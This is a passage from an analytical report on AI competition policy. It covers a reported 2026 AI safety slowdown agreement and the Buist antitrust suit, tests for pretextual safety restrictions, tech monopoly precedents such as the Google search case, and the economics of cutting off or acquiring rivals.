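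Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay. He wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, by then the chairman of the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC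 chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a lasting barrier against competitors. The exemption would be much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Companies could use that waiver to compare accidents and test results, but they would need a broader exemption to agree on how fast to improve their products.

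Ferguson's argument has some force. A testing bill of $50 million a year would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had answered a similar charge in August by saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier companies down, and that the effect of regulation depended on its contents. His answer would be stronger, and Ferguson's argument weaker, if the rules exempted small developers instead of charging every company the same fee.

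President Trump raised almost the opposite objection, asking why the companies wanted regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could hardly both ruin the leading developers and protect them from competition, so the two officials either had different rules in mind or disagreed about their effect.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and three times the loss they prove.

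The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, so in their account the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They don't allege that the safety concerns were fake. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence of intent, arguing that if the companies knew they might need permission and went ahead without it, they intended to coordinate.

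That inference seems weak by itself. A company that asks whether a discussion is legal may just want to obey the law, and treating the question as evidence of guilt would discourage others from asking. The plaintiffs can make more use of a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Much depends on what the companies discussed, because sharing a method for detecting runaway agents is very different from agreeing to delay a model.

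The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. In the coverage of 19 and 20 September, the case had not gone beyond the complaint, so the agreement remains an allegation.

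Other critics opposed the exemption but not the talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough. If Miller is right, the companies would not need a waiver for much of the work Amodei described, and would need one mainly for limits on speed.

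### Four tests for pretext

Motives are hard to prove and often mixed, so examining how a restriction works is more useful. Four questions help distinguish a real safety measure from a pretext for holding rivals back.

**Does the rule bind the developer's own use?** A developer that fears criminals will use its model to break into banks can reasonably keep the model for its own engineers, so Anthropic's ability to use Mythos Preview internally is little reason to doubt that the restriction is a safety measure. If the danger comes from AI improving itself, things could also go wrong in the developer's own laboratory, so the reported limit on research abilities would pass this test only if it also covered Anthropic's researchers. A pacing agreement would pass if it limited all development, but not if it limited only releases, because each company could then continue at full speed in private.

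A safety restriction should be the narrowest one that works. In April, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public because of one group of abilities. Two months later it released Fable 5 with safeguards on particular requests. The wider restriction was justified only if those safeguards weren't ready in April, and only until they were. Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations meets this test better than the broad exemption that Law360 describes. Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption weakens the case for both.

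**Are like cases treated alike?** A rival AI developer and a bank may have equally important software to protect. If the bank gets early access to a hacking model and the rival doesn't, the model's developer should be able to point to a difference in risk, such as the rival's poor security or record of distillation, and not just to the fact that they compete. Commercial cut-offs often fail this test, as when Windsurf lost access to Claude because of reports about who might buy it. A pacing agreement raises the same problem on a larger scale, since four leading companies might choose a limit that harms Cohere far more than it harms them.

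**Can an outsider verify it?** Mythos Preview does fairly well on this test, because a government institute tested the model and confirmed that it could do something no earlier model had done. Checking the pace of development is harder, because evaluators would have to see a company's unreleased models, the computing power it uses for training and the work its AI does on the next model. Employee-like access could give them much of this. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that outside audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies made their commitments firm and public. Until then, a company could withdraw an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding.

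## What have earlier dominant technology firms done?

The AI companies in these disputes all gave respectable reasons for what they did, and outsiders could seldom check those reasons. A court can make a company hand over its emails and make its executives testify under oath, so the best evidence for the third premise, that a dominant company would use its power against rivals, comes from older technology firms that have been taken to court. Google's search case is the most recent and the closest to AI.

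### How Google paid to be the default

When someone types a question into a web browser's address bar, the browser sends it to a default search engine, which the maker of the phone or browser usually chooses. Users can pick another, but they rarely do, and many don't know the setting exists.

Google paid phone makers, browser makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion for these defaults in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which cites the trial court's findings. Apple received $20 billion in 2022. Apple's first licence from Google had left it free to offer other search engines too. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began to give Apple a share of its advertising revenue in return for being the only default. Apple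 asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012, and Google refused to share revenue on any other terms.

Google could also use its app store as leverage over the makers of Android phones. Customers expect an Android phone to have the Play Store, which Google licensed for free, but only to companies that also put Google's search box on the home screen and installed its Chrome browser. Under separate agreements, Google gave Samsung, Motorola and the large American carriers a share of search revenue if they didn't preinstall or promote a rival search engine.

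These deals covered about half of all searches in the United States. Another fifth came from people who had downloaded Chrome, which also sends searches to Google. Rivals lost both sales and user data, which search engines use to learn which results are useful. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed over 17 years to collect as much. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it couldn't get good placement. The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

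On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation, by maintaining monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) repeats his finding that "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." Google had been able to raise the price of those advertisements, often by 5 to 15% at a time, without considering competitors' prices.

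Google won part of the case. Mehta held that Google's tool for managing ad campaigns didn't have to offer the same features for Microsoft's advertising platform as for Google's own. The states also failed to show that Google's treatment of specialised sites such as Expedia had harmed competition in the markets at issue. Mehta declined to decide whether Google had meant to harm competition, because the law doesn't require a finding of intent. The ruling establishes what Google did and what effect it had, but not why. Still, Google insisted on exclusivity after it became worried about Yahoo, which is fairly good evidence that it understood exclusivity would hinder rivals.

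### What the court ordered, and why it covers AI

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, and Android too if milder measures failed. It also wanted to ban payments for default placement. Google proposed a three-year remedy that did little more than end exclusive contracts. In September 2025, Mehta chose a six-year remedy that fell between the two proposals.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android because Google hadn't used either to impose the illegal restrictions. He also let Google keep paying for defaults, since a ban would hurt the browser and phone makers that rely partly on the money. But Google may no longer make payments or licences conditional on a partner refusing to carry rivals. It must also renegotiate its default deals every year. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) notes that this gives AI companies in particular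 a regular chance to compete for the best placements.

Google must also help its competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires it to share parts of its search index and, at least twice, some of the data it collects from users. Rivals that qualify pay only the marginal cost. For five years Google must also supply them with search results through an API, on terms at least as good as those in its best existing contracts. They can use these results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a smaller share later, so they have a reason to build their own search engines.

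A judge could adapt these rules for a dominant AI developer. Google must continue to serve its competitors, and it may store and use the queries they send only within the strictest limits in its current contracts. But Mehta rejected the government's request for a general ban on retaliation as too vague.

In the original trial in 2023, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but at the remedies hearing in April 2025 the first witness discussed them. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots instead. Google argued that the court should not regulate chatbots, because they were outside the markets it had been found to monopolise. Mehta disagreed, writing that Google can't use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for AI products,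 and he applied the ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app.

AI companies can also receive the search data if they plan to compete with Google in search or can show that they will compete with it from outside that market. Fortune (2025) quotes Mehta explaining that the size of Google's index gives it an advantage over AI companies as well as small search engines. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he named OpenAI as a company that would have no trouble staying qualified for the data.

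Google, which already had a monopoly in an older market, also signed contracts that restricted its new AI competitors. The contracts limited three Android partners' freedom to install and promote rival AI assistants. Google wrote to the partners to waive those terms a few weeks before the remedies hearing, when Judge Mehta was about to examine them. Mehta didn't find that the terms had harmed any AI company.

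### Six years, and an appeal still to come

The Justice Department and 11 states filed the first complaint more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another 38 states and territories sued two months after that complaint.

| Date | Event | Time since the first complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | Justice Department and 11 states sue | – |
| 12 September 2023 | Trial begins | 2 years 10 months |
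| 5 August 2024 | Judge finds illegal monopolies | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 September 2025 | Judge decides on remedies | 4 years 10 months |
| 5 December 2025 | Final judgment | 5 years 1 month |
| 16 January 2026 | Google appeals | 5 years 2 months |
| 3 February 2026 | Justice Department and states appeal | 5 years 3 months |
| 21 October 2026 | Government files its final brief | 6 years |

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole finding. The company argued in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that people use Google because they like it, that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality, and that sharing search data would endanger users' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own products. Google wrote in its May brief that it had "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google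 Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*).

The main finding holds even though Google probably would have kept many of its users without the contracts, and Mehta agreed that they weren't the only reason for its monopoly. A company with the best product can still break the law by keeping rivals from the best ways to reach customers. And if it really is everyone's first choice, it's hard to see why it needed to pay for exclusivity.

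The government is appealing too. It no longer asks for the sale of Chrome, but it wants the ban on payments. Mehta accepted that a ban might stimulate competition and that, without one, phone and browser makers would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. The government argues that he was wrong to put possible harm to those companies ahead of restoring competition. Without a ban, the states argue in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Mehta has said he might reconsider if competition doesn't recover.

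The government and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court still hadn't set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October.

Rivals have had to wait for the data. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing part of the judgment during the appeal, because the sharing was still months away and could not yet be harming Google. Google has since complained that the government's plans for carrying out the remedies go further than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

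Google lost a second case in April 2025, when a federal judge in Virginia found that it had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that places advertisements on websites. The judge later ordered Google to open up the technology but refused to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

### Microsoft and Netscape

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of ordinary personal computers in the 1990s. Netscape sold the leading web browser, which didn't compete with Windows directly but might have made Windows less important. The browser ran on several operating systems, so if programmers wrote software for it instead of for Windows, customers could switch to another system and keep their programs. Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, warned his executives about this in a May 1995 memo.

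Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away. It barred computer makers from removing Internet Explorer from the Windows desktop. It gave AOL, then the largest internet provider, a place on that desktop, and in return AOL agreed to promote Internet Explorer and limit its own distribution of other browsers. Microsoft also threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser.

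The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In June 2001, a federal appeals court unanimously held that the company had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly. By then, AOL had owned Netscape for more than two years.

The appeals court also found some of Microsoft's conduct lawful, including giving its browser away, and threw out a lower court's order to split the company in two. For liability, it was enough that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably be expected to help preserve the Windows monopoly, and the court didn't find that Netscape would have broken that monopoly if Microsoft had left it alone. The settlement that followed required Microsoft to let computer makers promote other browsers and to give rivals some of the technical information they needed to work with Windows.

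Of these cases, this one is the best evidence of a company using its control of one product against a rival that might make that product less necessary. A dominant AI developer could have the same reason to act against a coding tool that lets customers switch between models.

### Facebook's early warnings

Facebook learned about promising rivals through an app called Onavo Protect. It bought the app's maker, a start-up called Onavo, in October 2013. Onavo promised to keep people's internet use private by sending it through its own servers, which also let Facebook see which other apps they used and how often. In 2018, a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook charts comparing the reach of apps such as WhatsApp and Snapchat. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014.

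In 2023 the Federal Court of Australia ordered two subsidiaries of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay a total of A$20 million for misleading Australians about Onavo Protect. They had advertised the app as a way to protect personal data without properly disclosing that Facebook would use the data for its own commercial purposes. The court did not find that watching competitors was illegal in itself.

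Facebook also cut some rivals off from its platform. When Twitter launched Vine, a video app, in January 2013, a Facebook executive proposed ending the app's access to a feature that helped users find their Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook had a rule against apps that copied its main features, and it dropped that rule in 2018.

The emails are genuine, but the government has won little in American courts. The FTC sued in December 2020, claiming that Facebook had kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by restricting rivals' access. In 2021 Judge James Boasberg rejected the claim about access, holding that a company may generally refuse to help its competitors and that the refusals at issue were too old to justify an injunction.

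The claim about the purchases went to trial in 2025. On 18 November Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta, because the FTC hadn't shown that it was *still* a monopolist. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. But people had largely stopped using Meta's apps that way. Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on things like short videos from strangers, for which TikTok and YouTube were substitutes.

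Boasberg didn't decide whether Meta had been a monopolist when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. His ruling is a reason not to treat Meta as a proven abuser of monopoly power, though the FTC has appealed. But the ruling doesn't contradict the evidence that Facebook watched rising competitors and withdrew access from at least one of them.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon sells goods on the online marketplace it runs for other sellers, so it can see how well its competitors' products sell. In November 2020 the European Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon's retail business had used sellers' private data, such as order numbers and revenues, to decide which products to sell and how to price them. That would have let Amazon avoid some of the risks of retail by copying what had already worked for other sellers.

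In December 2022 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Amazon without reaching a final decision on whether the company had broken the law. Amazon, which disputed some of the Commission's conclusions, agreed not to use sellers' non-public data to compete with them. It also agreed to treat sellers equally when choosing which offer to feature most prominently, and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. An independent trustee monitors the commitments, and the Commission can fine Amazon for a breach without proving that the original conduct was illegal.

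The case is weaker evidence than the Google and Microsoft cases because the accusation was never tested in court. But it is the closest precedent for the fear that an AI developer would study its customers' prompts.

### Dominance lost and power left unused

Many dominant technology firms have lost their position. IBM was so powerful in 1969 that the US government sued to break it up. The government dropped the case as "without merit" in 1982, a few months after IBM launched a personal computer with an operating system from Microsoft. IBM soon lost control of the personal computer business. Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90% of browser use in the early 2000s, but Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012. Microsoft also failed to dominate smartphones.

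These defeats are stronger evidence against the first premise, that dominance lasts, than against the third. Microsoft did lose the browser market, but to a different company and more than ten years after it used its power against Netscape, so the loss did not help Netscape.

Better evidence against the third premise comes from companies that could have hurt a rival and didn't. Netflix has run its service on Amazon's cloud for years while competing with Amazon's own video service, and there is no public sign that Amazon has tried to cut it off. Samsung sells Apple screens for phones that compete with Samsung's own. Neither supplier had a monopoly, so each had more to lose by mistreating a large customer than a dominant AI developer would. Still, these cases show that a supplier doesn't automatically attack a customer it competes with.

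The US government sued AT&T, the telephone monopoly, in 1949 to separate it from its equipment maker. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept the equipment maker but had to license its 7,820 existing patents to other American companies free of charge. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than telephones.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by the economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues, compared later patents that built on AT&T's inventions with patents that built on similar inventions whose owners could still charge for them. It found that the free licences produced a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but it found no effect within telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out of the market.

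The result is partly encouraging, because it means that other people can build businesses on a monopolist's technology. But sharing technology did not help the companies that competed with AT&T directly. The American government similarly argues that search data won't help Google's rivals much if Google can still pay more than they can for every good place on a phone.

### How well does this predict an AI company's behaviour?

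Cases that reach court are a biased sample of how dominant firms behave. A large company makes thousands of decisions about its competitors every year, and nobody sues over the ones that leave those competitors alone. Government lawyers also choose the cases they expect to win. We therefore couldn't estimate how often dominant firms behave badly from even a long list of convictions.

The bias is smaller if one counts companies instead of decisions. The Justice Department or the FTC has brought a monopolisation case against each of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, which are among the most prominent technology companies. Courts have ruled against Microsoft and Google and in favour of Meta. Amazon and Apple still face trial, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Five companies are too few for a reliable percentage, and the agencies probably sued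 them partly because they were so big. Still, there is little reason to assume that the next dominant technology company will behave much better.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because some misconduct never comes to light, especially when the victim depends on the company that harmed it. The Justice Department says that Google systematically destroyed employees' messages, including for several years after it was told to preserve them for the lawsuit, and trained staff not to create "bad" evidence. Mehta did not punish Google for failing to preserve evidence. Still, a company that expects to end up in court has good reason to write less down, so there may well be less evidence in company emails in future cases.

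AI developers also differ from these companies. Google's search engine is free and funded by advertisers, so Google loses no search fees when a rival search engine fails. An AI developer often sells to its rivals and loses their payments when it cuts them off. AI customers, or at least programmers, also choose their models more deliberately than phone users choose a search engine. However, Facebook could use Onavo to learn that an app was popular, while an AI developer may receive the app's source code.

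The closest parallel with AI is in what prompts a dominant firm to act against another company. Google demanded exclusivity when it feared that Yahoo would replace it. Microsoft acted against a browser that could have made Windows less important, and Facebook cut off Vine on the day it launched. Most makers of Windows software and Facebook apps had no reason to fear such treatment. A dominant AI developer would therefore be most likely to act against another AI laboratory, or against a popular tool that made it easy to switch models. A start-up selling tax software would have less reason to expect to be cut off, unless the developer began selling tax software too.

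## Would suppressing rivals pay?

A developer that cuts off a rival that pays to use its model loses that revenue. From the 1950s onwards, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago argued that even a monopolist usually earns more by keeping such a customer. If their argument holds for AI, a dominant developer would rarely gain by cutting off the companies that build on its model.

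### Why a monopolist might leave its customers alone

Posner (1979), in *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, explains the idea with a mimeograph, an early office copying machine. Suppose a company has a patent on the machine and makes its customers buy its ink too. The company can't earn a second monopoly profit on the ink, because it can already take the full monopoly profit on the machine. Customers care about the total cost of making copies, so if the machine is already at its most profitable price, raising the price of ink drives away enough business to lower the company's profit.

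The same reasoning applies to a developer with the only model good enough for programming. Suppose customers would pay $45 a month for the developer's own coding tool and $50 for a rival's better one. Either tool costs $5 a month to run, and serving the model costs another $10. The developer makes $30 on each user of its own tool, but it can charge the rival up to $45 per user for the model and make $35. If it cut the rival off, it would lose $5 a month on each of the rival's users, even if they all switched to its own tool.

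Robert Bork was the best-known advocate of this view. *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement* (2018) lists the "single monopoly profit" among the main arguments he and others made against blocking mergers between suppliers and their customers. Posner concluded more broadly that a firm acting alone generally can't gain or strengthen a monopoly unless it is "irrationally willing to trade profits for position".

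The argument helps explain why many suppliers serve their competitors without trouble, but it needs strict assumptions. One, which Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) point out in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, is that customers use all their inputs in fixed proportions. But a coding tool can send hard requests to the best model and easy ones to a cheap model, and if the best model's price rises, it will send fewer requests there. The developer then can't collect the full $35 through its model's price, so it may prefer to sell its own tool, which it can set to use only its own model. Elhauge (2009), in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*, argues more broadly that when a firm with market power makes customers buy two products together, its monopoly profits generally rise and consumers lose, unless the arrangement reduces costs enough.

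### Making a rival's supplies more expensive

A company can also gain by raising a rival's costs, even if the rival survives. Krattenmaker and Salop's clearest example is the aluminium maker Alcoa, which reportedly paid power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium producers. Alcoa bought no electricity from those companies, and Krattenmaker and Salop conclude that it was paying only for market power.

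Most exclusive contracts are less suspicious. If a company buys everything one supplier makes, it stops buying from the others, who then have more to sell to its rivals. Krattenmaker and Salop therefore propose two tests. The first is whether the contract unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and the second is whether the company can then raise its own prices. They imagine a maker of wooden matches that persuades two paper-clip suppliers not to serve one of its 24 competitors. The competitor can buy clips elsewhere or use staples, and 23 other firms still sell matches. They expected few complaints to pass both tests.

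An AI developer that reserved far more chips than it could use would pass the first test if chip makers couldn't expand production, but it would fail the second as long as one rival had enough chips to serve the customers the others lost. With only two leading developers, even just refusing to sell to a rival could be profitable. *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2018) describes an argument from 1990 in which a supplier stops selling to a rival, and the remaining supplier, now facing less competition, charges the rival more. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two sellers of AI models and one of them stopped supplying a rival coding tool, the other could charge the tool more, and the tool would survive as a weaker competitor.

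### The arithmetic of a cut-off

Suppose a developer earns a monthly profit of u on each user it reaches through a rival's product. If it cuts the rival off, a share d of those users moves to the developer's own product, where it earns a total profit of p on each, including its profit on the model. The cut-off pays if

d × p > u.

If u is $4 and p is $10, more than 40% of the users must move for suppression to pay. The share who would move depends heavily on what other models the rival can buy. The table below assumes that the rival has a million users and that 60% of those who leave it choose the developer's product.

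| Other model the rival could use | Users who leave the rival | d | Monthly result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | gains $2 million |
| A noticeably worse one | 50% | 30% | loses $1 million |
| One almost as good | 10% | 6% | loses $3.4 million |

In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra judged the leading models to be close substitutes, which would put most cut-offs in the bottom row. But competition also lowers u. If a price war cut the developer's profit on the rival's users to 50 cents, it would need only 5% of them to move. An article in Competition Policy International criticises practitioners for treating a supplier's low margin as a sign that it would gain by hurting its rivals, which the article calls "backwards" reasoning. A supplier's margin is often low precisely because its customers have good alternatives, and then few users would move.

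Dominance also has opposing effects on whether a cut-off is profitable. It raises d, because the rival has nowhere else to go, but it also lets the developer raise u. In the earlier example, the monopolist earned $35 through the rival and $30 through its own tool, so a cut-off can't be profitable even if d is 100%. This is the Chicago argument in symbols. A dominant developer is therefore more dangerous to its rivals when something stops it from charging them as much as it would like, such as a rule that every customer must pay the same price.

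A shortage of chips also affects whether dropping a rival pays. If other customers are waiting and will pay as much as the rival does, a developer can sell them the rival's capacity and lose nothing. It then gains from any of the rival's users who switch to its own product, provided it earns more from them there. If AI research automation made the chips more valuable for internal research than for serving customers, a developer might drop a rival even if none of the rival's users switched.

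Competition authorities do this kind of calculation, which they call "vertical arithmetic". Pittman (2021), in *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis*, cites the joint venture between the cable company Comcast and the broadcaster NBCU as a case where it was useful. The results can change substantially with better data. When Microsoft wanted to buy Activision, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried that the company would withhold Activision's game Call of Duty from PlayStation, the main competitor to Microsoft's Xbox. In the CMA's survey, 24% of the game's players said they would switch away from PlayStation, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA presses pause on Microsoft's expansion in the gaming sector*. In February 2023 the CMA thought that withholding the game would be profitable in most scenarios. A month later, after receiving better data on what players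 actually bought, the CMA (2023) found that the strategy would be "significantly loss-making under any plausible scenario".

The CMA reversed its answer even though it could demand the companies' own figures. Outsiders have no comparable figures for d and p in AI, so they should be cautious about calling any particular cut-off profitable.

### Today's customer, tomorrow's competitor

This calculation leaves out what the rival might become. Fumagalli and Motta analyse a monopolist that sells an essential input and also makes the final product. In the first year, a more efficient company wants to sell the final product too, and in the second, another company may start selling the input. In AI, the first newcomer would be a start-up with a better coding tool and the second a new model developer.

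The monopolist gains if either a better tool or a cheaper model enters the market, but loses if both do, because the two newcomers can then deal with each other. It can charge the maker of a better tool more for its own model, and it can buy a cheaper model on good terms if there is no other buyer. In an invented example that follows the pattern the economic model assumes, the monopolist earns $100 million a year alone, $120 million with one newcomer and $60 million with both.

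| What the monopolist does | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the start-up, and a new developer enters | $120m | $60m | $180m |
| Refuses, and the new developer stays out | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| Refuses, but the new developer enters anyway | $100m | $120m | $220m |

Refusing costs the monopolist $20 million this year but earns it more than that the next. Surprisingly, the monopolist gains most when it can't keep the new developer out, because it then owns the only tool through which that developer can reach customers. Carlton and Waldman (2002) found a related motive for forcing customers to take two products together. In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, they argued that this could help a dominant firm stay dominant through rapid technological change. Fumagalli and Motta think the theory fits the Microsoft case well.

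The strategy works only if the start-up can't survive without the monopolist's input. Fumagalli and Motta also find that refusing to supply the input is less likely to succeed when one company enters both markets, since each half of its business makes the other half more profitable. By that reasoning, a coding tool and a model developer under one owner, as Cursor and xAI now are, would be harder to shut out than either alone.

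The earlier calculation can be extended to include future competition. In the middle row of the cut-off table, the developer loses $1 million a month. Suppose the rival has a 5% chance of becoming a competitor that would cost the developer $1 billion in profit, and the cut-off lowers that chance to 3%. The expected saving is $20 million, enough to cover 20 months of losses. But a cut-off can also raise that chance, since Cursor and xAI both put more effort into their own models when they couldn't rely on a supplier. If it rose to 7%, the developer would lose an expected $20 million in future profit on top of the $1 million a month.

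### Buying a rival to stop its work

The drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop the drug. The FTC alleged that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tried to measure how often this happens by following more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years, regardless of who owned them. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of condition in the same way as the one it bought. A buyer that wanted only to develop what it bought would have no special reason to abandon overlapping projects.

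Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development after the purchase than projects bought by companies without an overlap. The two groups had progressed at similar rates before the purchase. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had most to lose, in markets where few drugs competed and the buyer's own patent was far from expiring.

Cunningham and colleagues checked several innocent explanations. The result also held for companies that had just one project, so buyers keeping only the best of several projects doesn't fully explain it. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers wanted the scientists. Development hadn't slowed before the purchases, as it might have if the projects were already failing. Unlike other purchases, overlapping ones also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the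 FTC.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions. This is good evidence that some companies buy rivals to stop their projects, though the motive is inferred from the pattern, not observed. The overall effect on society is unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company also encourages people to start new projects.

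The percentage probably doesn't carry over to AI. A company that buys a drug project gets the rights to a specific molecule, but the engineers who built a coding tool can leave and build another. AI companies also often buy start-ups for their staff, a motive that explained little in the drug data. The link with weak competition is more likely to carry over. If it does, a dominant developer would probably have a stronger motive to buy start-ups to suppress competition than any developer has now.

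### Leaders who want something other than profit

Posner's exception for firms that trade profits for position may matter more in AI than it did in mimeographs. A leader who believes that a rival's AI could cause a catastrophe, as OpenAI's founders feared of DeepMind, may accept losses that no sum of u and p would justify, and this isn't irrational given that belief. A leader may also want control for its own sake. Or it may think that the first company to automate AI research will win everything, so a year's lost revenue hardly matters.

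These motives could make a company treat its rivals better or worse than it would if it sought only profit. Korinek and Vipra judged in 2024 that OpenAI was not acting solely to maximise profit. Its leaders could therefore decline to cut off a rival for the sake of the company's mission, even if doing so would be profitable, or cut one off even if it would be unprofitable. A leader who thinks a rival is dangerous is also unlikely to see cutting it off as an abuse.

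Experimental evidence is mixed on the common claim that power itself changes those who hold it. Researchers commonly ask volunteers to recall a time they had power over somebody, then compare their behaviour with that of other volunteers. One well-known study concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a record of replications, reports that the Many Labs 3 project repeated the study in 2016 and found no evidence of the effect.

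*Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, by Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, partly defends the method. In four experiments, remembering having power had smaller or even opposite effects when the memory was hard to recall. That might explain some failed replications, but it also means that the results depend on a detail of the task. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020) also raises the concern that volunteers may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly.

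Pooling many experiments hasn't settled the matter. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined studies of whether a temporary feeling of power makes people less helpful or generous. One estimate, based on 105 results, was a drop of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.10), which is consistent with no average effect. A larger review of more than 400 studies, led by Tyler Sabey and described in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), found that power works more through people's emotions than through their thinking, and that it amplifies the traits they already have.

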